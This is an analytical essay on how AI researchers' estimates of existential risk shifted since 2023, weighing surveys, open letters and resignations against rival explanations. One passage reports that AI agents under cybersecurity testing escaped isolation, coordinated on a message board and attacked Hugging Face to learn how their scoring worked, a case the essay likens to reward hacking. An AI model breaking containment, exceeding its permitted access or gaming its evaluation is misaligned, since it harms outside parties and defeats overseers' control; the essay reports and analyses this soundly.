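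Bengio says he did not want to reach his conclusion. For a while he hoped somebody would reassure him, and he talked to people who thought everything would be fine. This counts against the suspicion that he adopted the worry because it was exciting. By 2026, though, he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that has raised about $35 million to develop what he considers a safer kind of AI. His wish to feel good about his work could now make the danger seem more real to him.

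Researchers who speak publicly about changing their minds are also a selected group. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and did not come to share their fears. In The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton says LeCun believes people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient. New capabilities were evidently not enough to change every expert's mind, and interviews with those who did change cannot show why experts reacted differently.

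Some people have moved in the opposite direction, including the writer who was drawn to AI risk by a promise of cosmic significance. That admission deserves as much weight as Bengio's.

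## How expert opinion has moved since 2023, and which explanations that fits

Measuring how far opinion has moved across the field requires asking similar people the same questions in different years, because a few famous people who changed their minds can't show how far the rest have moved. Only the ESPAI surveys come close to doing this. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

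| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | Median chance that such machines have an "extremely bad" effect | Median chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | By 2061 | 5% | (no such question) |
| 2022 | 738 | By 2060 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | By 2047 | 5% | 5% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but their median estimate of the danger was the same. The forecast for human-level AI had moved by only one year in the previous six.

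Grace and colleagues asked for dates in two ways, and both gave earlier dates than the 2022 survey. They asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and others what the probability would be after a given number of years. The first method put the even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, compared with the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years. Forecasts for specific abilities moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, respondents seem to have changed their long-term expectations of AI more than their short-term ones.

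The median can stay the same even when some answers change, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 55 out of 100 researchers say 5% or less and 45 say 10% or more. If four people switch from 5% to 10%, the median is still 5%, but if six switch, it rises to 10%. The unchanged median therefore rules out a large rise in concern between 2022 and 2023, but not a small one. It also barely reflects the views of the most worried researchers, whose high answers raised the 2023 average to 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes.

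The 2024 results are harder to compare. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but the words he quotes appear in two of Grace's questions. If his figure comes from the question in the last column of the table, the median at least doubled in a year. The other question asks about the same outcome when it results from people's inability to control AI. Its median was already 10% in 2023, when just over half of those who answered it gave 10% or more, so if Alexander means that question, concern may have hardly risen.

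Wording matters this much because the estimates are so uncertain. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a question similar to the one that produced 5%. A rise from 2% to 5% between two different surveys would therefore not be evidence that researchers had become more worried.

Support for safety research has risen more clearly, but much of the rise had happened by 2019. Alexander reports that 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than the 68% who did when Zhang and colleagues asked their broader question in 2019. ChatGPT was released three years after that survey, so it cannot explain most of the rise.

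### What worries researchers most

A 2024 University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict ESPAI. It asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, 2.0% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% a gradual loss of human agency. Even with no overlap, these add up to only about a tenth of the answers. Malicious use alone accounted for 10.6%, and more people named hype than existential risk.

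The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the survey asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that AI will spread false news might well name false news, yet still think the risk of extinction deserves far more work than it gets.

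O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that ESPAI treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how unsure they are. But an open question shows what comes to mind without showing how likely people think it is. ESPAI therefore better tests whether researchers reject the risk, while the London survey better tests whether they pay attention to it. In 2024 most researchers did not reject the risk, but it came readily to mind for only a few.

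The two samples also differ. The London team wrote to people who had posted papers in several areas of AI, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Only 7.6% responded, and they were not paid. Of those who responded, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Worry about catastrophe was more common among respondents who expected general AI. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. Among the quarter who disagreed, only 1% named either, while 10% named hype. Yet those who thought general AI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the question about inevitability gave no date, so the answers cannot show whether people who expected general AI soon were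 more worried than those who expected it in a century.

Opinion about the pace of AI may have changed since then. In the London survey, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). That is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so if the two samples were alike, many researchers must have changed their minds in about two years. But someone could want medical AI developed as quickly as possible and frontier AI stopped, or could support a slowdown because of unemployment rather than extinction. The new figure is good evidence of unease, but it doesn't measure the same thing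 as ESPAI and so can't extend that survey's record.

### Speaking in public

Experts' public statements changed much faster than their answers to confidential surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. People could sign it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, signed it although he was more worried about unreliable AI in the near future than about superintelligence.

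The one-sentence statement on extinction followed two months later (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the organisers hoped to overcome this obstacle. They kept the statement short enough for people with different reasons for worrying to sign it. The organisers evidently believed that researchers were holding back, but that doesn't prove they were.

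In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures by one count and slightly more by Field's. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

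Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The statement does not mention extinction, and its signers ask for the option of slowing down rather than for a slowdown. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is, and better evidence of what people at these companies now feel able to say under their own names. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, which a group lacks when its members keep their doubts to themselves.

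### The break-in and the resignation

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

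On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that he warned the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence. Coxon wrote in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He added that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press to sound sensible.

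Others at the leading companies spoke up within two days. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

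These warnings were news to the public, but they came from people who were already worried. Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano had all worked on AI safety before this, and Alexander quotes Christiano's earlier estimate of even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano's new warning was about how soon the danger might arrive. The September warnings are therefore good evidence that worried specialists had become more alarmed or more outspoken, but they are weak evidence about researchers who had never been worried.

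Company heads also began to call for a slowdown, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* describes. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reported that debate about whether AI doomsday scenarios are plausible had become more heated since the executives spoke. Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, still says he isn't worried.

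Many less famous researchers also doubt that today's methods will lead to general AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. They also cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Bao and colleagues classed fewer than 10% as sceptics. Because so many researchers hold mixed views, the labels "converted" and "unmoved" describe the field poorly.

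### Testing the explanations

Each explanation for the earlier dismissal implies something about who should change their mind, and when.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence since 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash against hype | Veterans of the AI winters move last | Hinton and Bengio moved early; LeCun did not move | Little support |
| Science fiction and fear of ridicule | People speak up once respected colleagues do, without new evidence of danger | Public warnings multiplied in 2023 while the confidential median stayed at 5% | Good fit for public silence |
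| Absurdity heuristic | Private estimates rise once respected people make the idea sound normal | No clear rise by late 2023 | Poor fit for typical researchers |
| Career incentives and funding | Those with most to lose stay least worried | Company scientists and executives gave some of the loudest warnings | Poor fit |
| Empirical culture | Concern follows demonstrations | OpenAI paused work after the break-in, but the 2023 statements came first | Partial fit |
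| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Concern follows exposure | Wide publicity in 2023 did not raise the median | Weak for estimates, untested for careful reading |
| No error | Concern follows timelines | Dates came forward by 13 years; urgency rose, but the median did not | Good fit for urgency, not for estimated danger |

The period between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the most useful for telling these explanations apart. In that time, newspapers repeatedly described the case for an AI catastrophe, and two of the most respected people in the field endorsed it. If ordinary researchers had dismissed the risk because they had never heard of it, or because nobody they respected believed in it, their estimates should have risen. The median estimate did not rise, but many more people made public statements. This fits the idea that researchers were already somewhat concerned in private and had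 been waiting until they could say so without looking foolish.

The same facts allow other readings. The people who signed in May 2023 were not a random sample, and some had changed their minds that spring even if the typical researcher hadn't. Reading headlines is not the same as studying an argument, so the survey shows only that publicity was not enough to change the typical view. Vael Gates's hour-long conversations, in which about half of the newcomers accepted the central argument, are better evidence of what careful exposure does. If Coxon is right that senior people still play down their fears to the press, ridicule continued to matter after the subject became respectable.

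ESPAI provides little evidence about whether veterans were reacting against earlier hype, because the typical respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI, and most began long after the last AI winter. The greater worry among newer researchers in the 2022 data fits the theory of a backlash against hype, but it fits the empirical-culture explanation equally well. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. That would fit the backlash theory if the failures of the 1970s and 1980s affected some Asian universities less, but many other differences could explain the gap, and it concerns when human-level AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be.

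The London survey supports a broader version of the theory, in which researchers distrust hype whatever its source. Respondents as a whole worried more about hype than about extinction, and worry about hype was most common among those who doubted that general AI was inevitable. These researchers could be reacting to the claims companies make today, without having thought about the AI winters.

Financial self-interest fits the evidence worst of the explanations. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and the scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that stand to lose a great deal if governments restrict AI. LeCun fits the explanation better, since he has a company to protect and his two fellow prizewinners do not, but he is one person and held the same view before he founded the company. Company researchers in the London survey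 were also somewhat more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

The original theory was that people who profit from AI would talk themselves out of believing in the risk. A defender of that theory might say that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave up little by asking for a coordinated slowdown, since no company loses its lead if all slow down together, and the signatories committed their employers to nothing. According to TechRadar, China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic". This is a reasonable ground for suspicion about policy, but the suspicion is that the companies are exploiting the risk, which is a different claim from the original theory.

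Whether the changes of 2023 fit the empirical-culture explanation depends on what evidence researchers were waiting for. ChatGPT showed that AI could do more than they had thought, but not that people might lose control of it. The changes fit well if researchers were waiting for evidence of ability. They fit poorly if it was evidence of danger, because the statement on extinction came three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, which was evidence of that kind, though limited. The agents attacked a real company to learn how a test worked. This resembles the robot that hides a mess to earn its reward, on a much larger scale, but it does not show that a machine would try to take control of the world.

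Some researchers do respond to measurements. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer security researcher Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. But the statement's main text rests on a forecast about automated research. Its signatories warned about something that no experiment had yet shown, which a strict empiricist would have refused to do.

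### Did concern follow timelines?

The forecast dates moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimate of the danger stayed the same. This does not rule out the no-error explanation, because the survey questions about the danger set no deadline, so earlier dates need not change the answers.

As with Bengio's new dates, the risk within a fixed period rises. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, while the 2023 forecast for that year was 50%. If the chance of disaster from such AI stays at 5%, the chance that it arrives by 2047 and leads to disaster rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%. These figures are rough because they combine answers to separate questions, but a researcher could have good reason to feel more urgency while giving Grace the same answer as before.

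Public statements fit this well. Christiano stressed the very near term, and *Pacing the Frontier* based its request on the possibility that automated research was close. Neither statement depended on a new argument for why a powerful machine might be hard to control.

It is harder to explain why more researchers did not pay attention sooner. In 2023 the combined forecast put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 10%. The technology's distance had been a good reason to ignore the subject in 1990, but it was a much weaker reason for people who saw a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI within four years. Yet the following summer, very few respondents in the London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. The others may have ranked it second or third, or they may not have connected their forecasts with their daily work. The no-error explanation covers the first possibility but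 not the second.

### Why better AI fits almost every explanation

The rise in concern after GPT-4 is very little help in identifying what had kept concern low before, because several of the explanations would predict it. GPT-4 was a working demonstration, so it should have impressed researchers who wanted empirical evidence. It shortened timelines, which should matter if the no-error explanation is right. It could do some of the things that had been promised of earlier programs but not delivered, so it should have weakened the backlash against hype. It also made thinking machines sound less absurd, and it led journalists to explain the arguments to people who had not heard them. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds partly because of such systems, which made others feel freer to speak.

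Rising concern does little to separate two explanations that both predict it, and observations on which they disagree are more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two explanations are equally likely, and that concern has a 90% chance of rising as AI improves under the first and an 80% chance under the second. If concern then rises, the probability of the first explanation goes from 50% to only about 53%. Now suppose that publicity increases sharply, and that private estimates have a 70% chance of staying flat under the first explanation but only a 20% chance under the second. If they do stay flat, the probability of the first explanation, again starting from 50%, rises to about 78%.

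Changes in who answers the surveys make the problem worse. Grace draws a new sample each time, and because the field is young and growing, many of those who answered in 2023 were not eligible in 2016. The field's average opinion can shift because worried newcomers arrive, even if nobody changes their mind. Explanations of why researchers dismissed the risk are claims about individuals, so testing them properly would mean following the same researchers for years and recording what they had read, which systems they had used and what they thought their colleagues believed. Researchers at leading companies would be especially useful to follow because they see new systems before academics do. If their concern rose before each release and academics' concern rose afterwards, evidence about capabilities would be the more likely cause. If both groups' concern rose together after a well-known colleague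 spoke out, it would be more likely that researchers had come to feel free to voice concern.

### Whether a change of mind shows an earlier mistake

The growing concern does not prove that researchers who weren't worried early on had been unreasonable, though people who were worried early often treat it as proof. A reasonable estimate should change when the evidence does. A researcher in 2016 might have thought there was one chance in ten that AI would advance very quickly over the next decade, and put the risk of catastrophe at 23% if it did and 3% if it did not. Her overall estimate would then have been 5% (a tenth of 23% plus nine-tenths of 3%). If AI does advance very quickly, she should raise her estimate to 23%, but 5% was still the right answer to give in 2016.

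A reasonable forecaster should not keep missing in the same direction. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade when she signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that she had been "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress, however often she updated her predictions. Someone in that position has reason to make larger corrections than feel natural. Her experience is evidence of a real error, but about speed rather than danger.

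For the field as a whole, the evidence of such an error is mixed. The forecast date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, as it should if progress was roughly as fast as researchers expected. In the 2023 survey, a third of the comparable task forecasts moved later. But the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in that survey, and apparently earlier again in the next. One large correction could be bad luck, but if the date keeps moving earlier in every survey, it will become much harder to argue that researchers were simply following the evidence.
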